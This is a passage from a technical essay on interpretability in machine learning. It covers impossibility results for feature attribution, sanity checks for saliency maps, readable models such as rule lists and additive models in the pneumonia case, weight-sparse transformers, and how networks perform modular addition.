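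These results measure how much someone who knows almost nothing else about the model can learn from an explanation. A developer may know more, for example that the output never changes abruptly, and could disclose it. Günther and colleagues found that, when the slopes have a known limit, a gradient explanation becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee that the gradient varies only slowly in some region around the input. Their definition also leaves out whether an explanation reveals that a model uses a feature it should ignore, which users care about. The explanation of the newsgroup post would do little to narrow down the set of all possible text classifiers, yet it revealed that this one reacted to the word "Posting". A single case can prove that a model sometimes uses such a feature, but not that it never does.

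LIME, SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals also leave out the steps inside the model. Some other explanations of single predictions trace those steps, such as attribution graphs for individual prompts to language models.

### Attributions can mislead close to the input too

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not guarantee that an attribution describes the model even near the input it explains. This section has so far assumed that it does. The theorems apply to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model.

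The central theorem is that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model behaves that way and gets that number as its attribution. If income is the only input, for example, completeness requires its attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. We can leave the model unchanged for everyone who earns about as much as the applicant, and raise or lower the scores of people who earn far more. This changes the average, and therefore the attribution, but not how the model responds to a small raise in the applicant's pay. So we can't infer from a zero attribution that income has no effect, or from a positive one that earning more would help.

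It follows that attributions alone cannot settle even simple questions about a feature, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. For any way of deciding this from the attribution, the guaranteed chance of being right when the output rises and the guaranteed chance of being right when it falls add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The theorem requires that the model could be any of a fairly modest range of piecewise linear functions, a condition that ordinary ReLU networks satisfy, and that the baseline includes some data outside the neighbourhood in question.

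People have drawn the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain criteria for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce models like those in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues answered this objection in two ways. They first considered a simple family of models with one input, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the data, at least a quarter of the time the sign of any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 does not match the direction in which the output changes as x increases.

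They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test examples. They measured the true effect of a feature by moving it up and down by up to a tenth of its range and recording the output. They then checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was especially sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

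The networks were small, and the experiments used only simple rules for turning an attribution into an answer, so someone who understands the data well might do better. Still, the more elaborate methods often did worse than the plain gradient, probably because these questions are about small changes to the input. The gradient measures the effect of such changes, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients also include how the model behaves on inputs far from the one being explained.

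Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark, one can alter the watermark many times and run the classifier on each version. They calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would give no false alarms and a more than 90% chance of detecting a sensitivity of the size they consider. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and the result applies only to that X-ray.

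### Explanations that ignore the model

We can't learn much about a model from an explanation that would look the same for a different model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps for this defect in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers, including the large network Inception v3, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. Randomizing all the weights erases everything a network learned, so its saliency maps should look different.

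The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers the researchers randomized. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost immediately. Some of the picture always remains visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the input (or by its difference from a baseline).

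In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled pairs. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. The gradient maps again changed considerably, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Some saliency maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model. People who judged the maps by eye could easily have mistaken them for good explanations.

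*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, arguing that the outcome of the tests depends on the images. It describes tasks in which each image contains more than one object but only one determines the label. On these tasks, the maps from Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and differed visibly from the maps for a random network. The 2018 failures may therefore reflect how Guided Backpropagation behaves on those datasets more than how it behaves in general. They are still a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks plausible.

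Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model's weights in some way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same randomization to a new image classifier with built-in saliency maps, finds that the maps change a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test does not support that stronger conclusion. Shapley values also depend on the weights, yet they were the same for Models A and B.

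### What knowledge of the inside adds

An attribution can be entirely correct and still not show which rule the model used. The image model CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "phone" as a phone. LIME could grey out parts of the photograph and show that the classification depended on the label, but several rules would produce that result. CLIP might read the word. It might respond to any white rectangle, because many phones in its training images were white rectangles, or it might treat anything that covers part of a fruit as the main object. These rules would give different answers for other photographs. If the label said "pizza", a model that reads would tend to answer "pizza", while a model that responds to white rectangles would still answer "phone".

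CLIP has neurons that respond to both images and text, which supports the explanation that it reads. Kästner and Crook add that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted the mistake, and they ask us to imagine a similar weakness in an airport system that scans for weapons.

Sticking a different label on the apple would probably have shown which rule CLIP follows, without any look inside, since the rival rules make different predictions. But somebody has to think of that experiment, and there are far too many possible images to try them all. A tester who knows about the neurons knows which images to try. This seems to me a more modest advantage than a full account of how CLIP works, which nobody has, but none of the attribution methods provides it.

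### Pooling many explanations

Users can look at more than one explanation. To help them choose which ones, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced SP-LIME alongside LIME. It picks a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the most important features without repeating each other. In their experiments, non-experts used LIME's explanations to tell which of two classifiers would do better in the real world.

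Pooling explanations does distinguish Model A from Model B. For an applicant with a job and no home, the Shapley values for the job and the home are 1/8 and −3/8 in Model A, and 3/8 and −3/8 in Model B. Explanations of all four kinds of applicant are enough to reconstruct either model's outputs, since the Shapley values for each applicant add up to the output minus the average. But running the model four times and recording the outputs would be simpler. With 30 yes-or-no features there are more than a billion possible applicants, so anyone who pools explanations has to work from a sample and assume that the model does nothing unexpected on the rest. Even a complete collection would only list the model's answers without the rule that produces them, like the lookup table for addition.

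Most people who pool SHAP values keep only one importance score per feature, which is the average size of its values, ignoring their signs. For Model A, this score is 1/4 for the job and 1/4 for the home. The weighted sum −1/4 + 1/2 x₁ + 1/2 x₂ has the same scores and the same average output. With a cut-off at zero, it approves anyone with a job or a home, so these averages don't distinguish "and" from "or".

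Scientists often use these averages to decide which features they can ignore. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found that even a SHAP value of zero at every point in the data does not guarantee that a feature can be ignored. In their example, the data lie on a ring, and the model's output clearly depends on both coordinates. SHAP draws the coordinates independently and so runs the model on points off the ring, where the model's outputs cancel the effect of one coordinate. They constructed this model deliberately, and such models may be rare in practice.

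They offer an easy remedy, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the explanations also cover the unusual combinations. They proved that a feature with a small average score on the shuffled data has little effect and can safely be dropped. Pooled local explanations can therefore support a general conclusion about which inputs the model doesn't need, but they don't show what it does with the rest.

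Correlated features can also make importance rankings unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider a lender that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, which are usually strongly related. A model can put most of the weight on either one and predict about equally well. If the lender retrains the model with the same data and method but a different random seed, the most important feature may change from income to the ratio. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found this instability in 68% of them.

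They also proved, and checked by computer, that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. If two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same when one model replaces the other must misdescribe one of them or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues don't attribute the reversals to an error in SHAP, which correctly computes the values for each model. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but it produced ties between interchangeable features, and the average doesn't describe the single model that the lender uses.

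Some researchers have responded by attributing the output to groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this and proves that attributions to single features fail even for some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. This would suit Model A, where the job and the home count only in combination. But a person or an algorithm still has to find the right groups, and in a large network that is a good part of the work of finding the rule.

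Kästner and Crook doubt that pooling can ever reveal how a complex model works inside, because the separate results remain unconnected until someone investigates how the model's parts interact. They would still keep the older methods, because working out a model's internal organisation takes a great deal of time, money and skill, and they think attributions can help by suggesting where to look.

### When one explanation is enough

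The other main reply is that many people don't need the logic of the model. The refused applicant may only want to know how to get the loan, and "reduce your debt below $15,000" is a complete answer to that question. The applicant can act on it without knowing about anyone else's application, and the lender can check it by running the model once with the lower debt. Kästner and Crook count counterfactual explanations among the field's successes for this reason, and they accept that some methods fully explain particular decisions.

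This is right as long as the explanation answers the question asked. A SHAP value of −1 for debt would have been a worse answer, because it compares the applicant with the average and doesn't show what would change the decision. Even the counterfactual holds only while the lender keeps the same model, and an applicant who spends a year paying off debt may come back to a different one.

Some complaints can't be settled with one explanation, whatever the law entitles an applicant to know. Suppose the applicant suspects that the lender is stricter about debt with people from certain neighbourhoods. The $15,000 threshold may be accurate for this applicant even if the threshold for someone with the same income in another neighbourhood is $20,000. To find out, the applicant would need to see many more decisions about other people, or the rule itself.

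## Models simple enough to read

If a lender's model is short enough to publish, applicants can read the rule itself instead of piecing it together from explanations of separate decisions. The loan score in the first section is one such model. It is a weighted sum, and several other kinds of readable model can express rules that a weighted sum can't.

### Rule lists, small trees and points

A rule list is a series of if-then rules. The user goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether the police will arrest somebody within two years of release from jail:

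- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is the entire model. A reader can see at once that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, whatever his record, and can object to that. A program called CORELS found the list in data from Florida by minimizing

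share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, each additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add one condition at a time, choosing whichever looks best at the time, and Rudin writes that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS finds the best possible list. It took less than a minute here because a set of theorems let it skip most of the candidates.

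A small decision tree is readable for the same reason. Someone can keep six leaves in mind at once, but not the 10,000 leaves of the tree in the second section. A scoring system is a weighted sum whose weights are small whole numbers. Rudin reproduces one with five items that estimates the risk of arrest within three years. For example, it adds a point for people aged 18 to 24 at release and subtracts a point for those aged 40 or over. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 2 means 73%. Doctors have long used hand-made scores like this.

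### Additive models

A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected output, such as a probability of death. The function g turns it into a score that can be any number, and β₀ is the same for everybody. Each f is a curve for one feature, learned in training. To get a prediction, a reader finds the person's value for each feature on its curve and adds up the heights. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. The loan score with an extra neuron that made income count for more above $50,000 was also an additive model, with a bend in its income curve.

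Such a model has only one curve for debt, so debt can't count in favour of homeowners and against tenants. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, therefore added terms for some pairs of features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as heat maps. Their program fits the single-feature curves first, then selects the pairs that best account for the remaining errors.

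Caruana and colleagues trained a model on the records of pneumonia patients, using 46 features and ten pairs of features. Its curve for age is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, and reaches +0.35 at 86. These values are in log odds, so being 86 instead of 50 nearly doubles the predicted odds of dying if everything else is equal. The curve jumps slightly at 67, which they tentatively connect with retirement and its effects on activity and health insurance. It falls after 100, but they suspect that the fall isn't real, because the data include very few patients that old.

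Some curves reflect how the data was recorded more than they reflect the disease. The heart rate curve, for example, is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the researchers checked, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients at low risk of death, whom doctors could treat without admitting them to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

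The project also tested a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of these rules was the mistake described in the first section, that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this aggressive treatment produced the pattern. Since the project's purpose was to decide who needed to be in hospital, using a model that followed the records could have led doctors to send these patients home.

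The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

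The additive model of 2015 used data on 14,199 patients from that project, about 11% of whom had died. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The terms for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it. Reading the rules had exposed the asthma problem, but the others stayed hidden for two decades, until somebody read the more detailed additive model.

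Doctors can repair the additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They can't work out from the records how far to raise it, because most of the asthma patients in them received intensive care, so they have to rely on medical judgement. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) noted in a talk that the original version is a good model for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care.

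The method produced a less readable model on a larger problem. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. The additive model was about as accurate as the best alternative, but it had more than 4,000 terms, and they didn't try to examine them all. Instead, they explained its predictions for three patients by listing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. These explanations are exact, unlike LIME's, because the model does add up those numbers, but each one explains only a single prediction.

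### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, people should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly accurate one could replace the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which cases make up the other 10%.

This applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, but a narrower statement can be entirely true. For example, the refused applicant would have got the loan with a debt below $15,000, although that fact alone isn't enough to replace the model.

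Rudin adds that even a successful imitation may work differently from the original. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its model depended on race, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS might use only those and still produce the same pattern.

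The next premise is that mistakes in these settings are serious enough to justify the work of building a readable model, which can require expert knowledge and a lot of computation. Complicated models also make mistakes by their operators more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A judge who can't see that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime may also not know to consider it separately.

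The last premise is that a readable model can usually match or nearly match the accuracy of a black box. Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data, meaning tables with clearly defined columns. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the researchers correct the data, which improved accuracy much more. In a 2018 FICO competition, entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. A readable additive model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

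Rudin also offers a theoretical reason. For a finite dataset, there are usually many different models with almost the same accuracy, together called the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models. But the argument doesn't show how large the set is for any particular problem, and Rudin concedes that the simple models in it may be hard to find.

Readable models sometimes match black boxes in accuracy, but the evidence doesn't show that they always do. The three-rule list predicts about as well as COMPAS, but human experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin says it would probably be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison is weak evidence about neural networks. In the pneumonia project, logistic regression was much less accurate than the networks on one dataset. On the other, the gap was smaller and the additive models nearly closed it. On hospital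 readmission, the additive models kept their accuracy by growing too long to read. These objections don't undermine one of Rudin's policy proposals, which would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. Others could then judge whether the difference justifies using the black box.

Images are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about a few pixels would be useless. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-colored sparrows it was trained on, and the output is a weighted sum of these similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the standard networks they were built from. A reader can follow the final sum, but the layers that calculate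 the similarities are as hard to read as those in a standard network.

Many other designs have this limitation. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe networks that build their predictions from concepts, logical rules or contributions of separate features. They warn that having a separate component for each contribution doesn't guarantee that the contributions mean anything, since the values inside may still reflect accidental correlations. For images, these models often assign contributions to a small set of features extracted by an earlier part of the network, and then only estimate which pixels were responsible.

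### Whether people benefit from a clear model

The doctors in the pneumonia project examined a model before anyone used it. People who use a model's predictions every day might not benefit in the same way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices using a weighted sum.

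The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, presented either with its weights visible or as a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight facts about each, and the models' rounded predictions were almost always identical, so only the models' presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

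People who saw the clear model with two features guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights. An eight-term sum is simulatable by Lipton's definition, since anyone could work it out with a pencil, but these participants evidently didn't do the calculation.

Being able to guess the model's predictions didn't help people use them better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prediction. The group with the clear two-feature model deviated from its predictions about as much as the group with the eight-feature black box did (p = 0.5).

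The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the models fail. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom and so priced it much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, had the same result. On an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

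The most likely explanation is that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw a model, and those with clear models then corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of a clear model essentially disappeared.

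The participants were members of the public recruited online for a small flat payment, and a professional valuer might do better. Still, the results count against assuming that a person who can see how a model works will notice when it is wrong. They don't undermine the pneumonia case, where experts had time to look for faults in the model itself.

### Questions that are hard even for a computer

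When a user can't answer a question about a model by reading it, they can ask a computer to work it out. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard this is for different kinds of model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extends the comparison from one input to all inputs. Both papers cover classifiers whose inputs are yes-or-no features. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows at a moderate (polynomial) rate with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no method is that fast in every case if P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe.

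| Question | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest answers this applicant could change to reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of this applicant's answers that settles the decision? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| How many of the possible applicants with certain answers get approved? | Easy only if the weights are small whole numbers | Easy | Hard |
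| What is the smallest set of features that settles the decision for every applicant? | Easy only if the weights are small whole numbers | Easy | Hard |

For a weighted sum, a program can easily find the answers that settle one applicant's decision. It ranks the answers by how far changing each would push the score towards the opposite decision, then keeps them in order, largest push first, until changing the rest can't reverse the decision. In a tree, the answers along the applicant's path always settle the decision, but a smaller set may be enough, and finding the smallest is hard.

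The order reverses when the question covers all applicants. To find out whether a feature ever matters in a tree, a program can compare every pair of leaves, about half a million pairs for a thousand leaves. In a weighted sum, a feature with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of the other features brings the score almost exactly to the cut-off. With 60 other features there are more than a billion billion combinations, and no known method avoids an enormous search in every case. Scoring systems avoid this problem because their weights are small whole numbers, so the program only has to track the few possible totals.

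Neural networks are hard in every row because they can imitate any logical formula. Even checking whether a given set of answers settles one decision can be intractable. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier. Weighted sums are like Rule 30 in that a person can read every weight and still be unable to work out some of the consequences.

### Language models with most of their weights removed

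A language model has no short table of meaningful inputs, so rule lists and additive curves are of little use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself more readable by training small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others the way neurons in ordinary (dense) networks do.

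They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used a second round of training to search for the smallest set of parts that could still do it, with every other part frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

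The quotation mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One early neuron is active on both kinds of opening mark, while a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. This describes the procedure for the whole task, which attributions don't do.

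Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Because the average falls as a list gets longer, Gao and colleagues predicted, before testing any, that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

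Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If the total size stays the same, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Increasing the total size improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect to build leading models this way. Interpreting each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, also took about a day's work.

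A small circuit may also misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) largely reproduced the smaller circuits on children's stories, then tested the search method on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this task, but the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that performed it with more than 95% accuracy.

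In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every example used in the search paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The search often found circuits that did this and failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori set the unused parts to zero, while OpenAI had set them to their average, and this may have made the problem worse. Drori attributes the failures to the search method and does not reject sparse training.

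Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks in advance. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short description of those places. A description counted only if it also held reliably on new text. They found such descriptions for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% of those from a sparse model trained on stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models. Sparse training helped, but most of the sampled weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

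An approach that takes less compute is to limit how many neurons can be active at once, without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer but only eight active for any token. They had another language model describe what each of 100 neurons responded to, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that had an eighth as many neurons and predicted text equally well.

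For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer neurons by themselves gave the expected next word at least 95% of its usual probability, and the median was 12. But each of these circuits explains the prediction for only one prompt, and the model's attention heads remain as dense as in any other transformer.

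## Recovering an algorithm from a trained network: addition on a clock face

Among ordinary dense networks, researchers have come closest to reading small ones trained to do arithmetic. The best-studied task is modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, a sum modulo p is the remainder after dividing the sum by p, so 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7.

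A network trained on this task receives each number from 0 to p − 1 as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input shows that 4 comes between 3 and 5. It outputs a score for each possible answer. If p is 113, there are 12,769 pairs of numbers, few enough that a network could store every answer, like the lookup table in the second section. In Marr's terms, the researchers already know the top level because they chose the task. They have to find the middle level, which is how the network represents numbers and what steps it carries out.

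### 3 + 5 modulo 7 by hand

The numbers 0 to 6 can be placed evenly around a clock face, 51.4° apart. The number 3 is then at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The two angles add up to 411.4°. Dropping a full turn of 360° leaves 51.4°, the position of 1, so the circle gives the remainder without dividing by 7.

A network can represent a position at angle A by its coordinates, cos A and sin A, and two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of a sum:

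cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The coordinates of 3 are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give (0.62, 0.78), which is where 1 sits.

The last step turns the position into an answer. For each candidate c, we rotate the sum back by the angle of c and take the cosine of the angle that remains. The right answer leaves an angle of zero, so it scores 1, the maximum. Its neighbours on the clock face, 0 and 2, score 0.62, so the right answer leads by only about 0.38.

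More clock faces increase the lead. On the face with frequency k, going up by one moves the hand k places instead of one. Adding up the cosines from several faces gives

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

where the sum runs over the chosen frequencies and 2π is a full turn.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
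| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores 1 on every face, while a wrong answer that scores high on one face scores low on another. With two frequencies the lead grows to 1.60, and with all three it is 3.5. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 are mirror images of 3, 2 and 1, so they add nothing. A softmax turns these scores into a probability for the right answer of 0.31 with one frequency, 0.59 with two and 0.85 with three. Larger weights would multiply all the scores and bring the probability closer to 1.

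Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. With 113 numbers on a single clock face, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours.

### A transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a small transformer adds this way. The transformer had one layer with 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too, so it can't have been relying only on stored answers.

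The network's embedding, the list of numbers it looks up for each symbol, contains the cosine and sine of that symbol's angle at a few frequencies. The attention and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The last weights turn these into cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for each candidate c and frequency k, and add up the cosines across frequencies. This transformer uses five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

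Nanda and colleagues discovered this with a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. Only six frequencies were significant in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the weights' size. The formula with five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the final scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activations.

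These patterns could have been a by-product of some other procedure, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten waves from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the loss of about 4.73 for a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

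The trigonometric identities require multiplying one cosine by another, but a neuron only adds up its inputs and passes the total through a ReLU. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations contained these products, but they did not fully explain how the ReLUs produced them.

### How neurons multiply

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, filled much of this gap by studying a simpler network. The network adds modulo 23 and has 512 neurons but no attention. Each neuron adds a weight for the first number, x, to a weight for the second, y, and applies a ReLU. It then multiplies the result by a separate output weight for each candidate answer j. For most of their analysis, they trained the network on all 529 input pairs because this made the weights easier to interpret.

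After training, every neuron's weights followed two waves:

input weight for the number n: α cos(ωn + φ)

output weight for the candidate j: β cos(ωj + ψ)

Here ω is 2πk/23, and each neuron has a single frequency k. The phases φ and ψ set where the waves start, and α and β are their heights. In every neuron, the output phase ψ was twice the input phase φ. The neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, and the heights were similar throughout the network.

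The doubled phase makes sense if we imagine that a neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. Squaring is a way to multiply by adding, since (u + v)² contains the product 2uv. Leaving out the height α, the neuron's input is

cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)

The last factor already contains x + y, but at half the required angle. The square of a cosine contains a cosine of twice the angle, so squaring turns ω(x + y)/2 + φ into ω(x + y) + 2φ. Multiplying by the output weight, whose phase is also 2φ, gives a contribution to candidate j's score that is proportional to

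cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [ cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ) ]

The first cosine inside the brackets is the clock-face score from the worked example. It doesn't depend on the phase φ, so it is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The other two cosines do depend on φ, so they vary between neurons and cancel when the network adds up many neurons with evenly spread phases. If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, the first cosine would cancel too.

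The same idea works if the two numbers have separate input weights with different phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the input phases are random and each output phase is the sum of the two input phases, the probability that a network of ReLU neurons adds correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The doubled phase is the special case where both input phases are the same.

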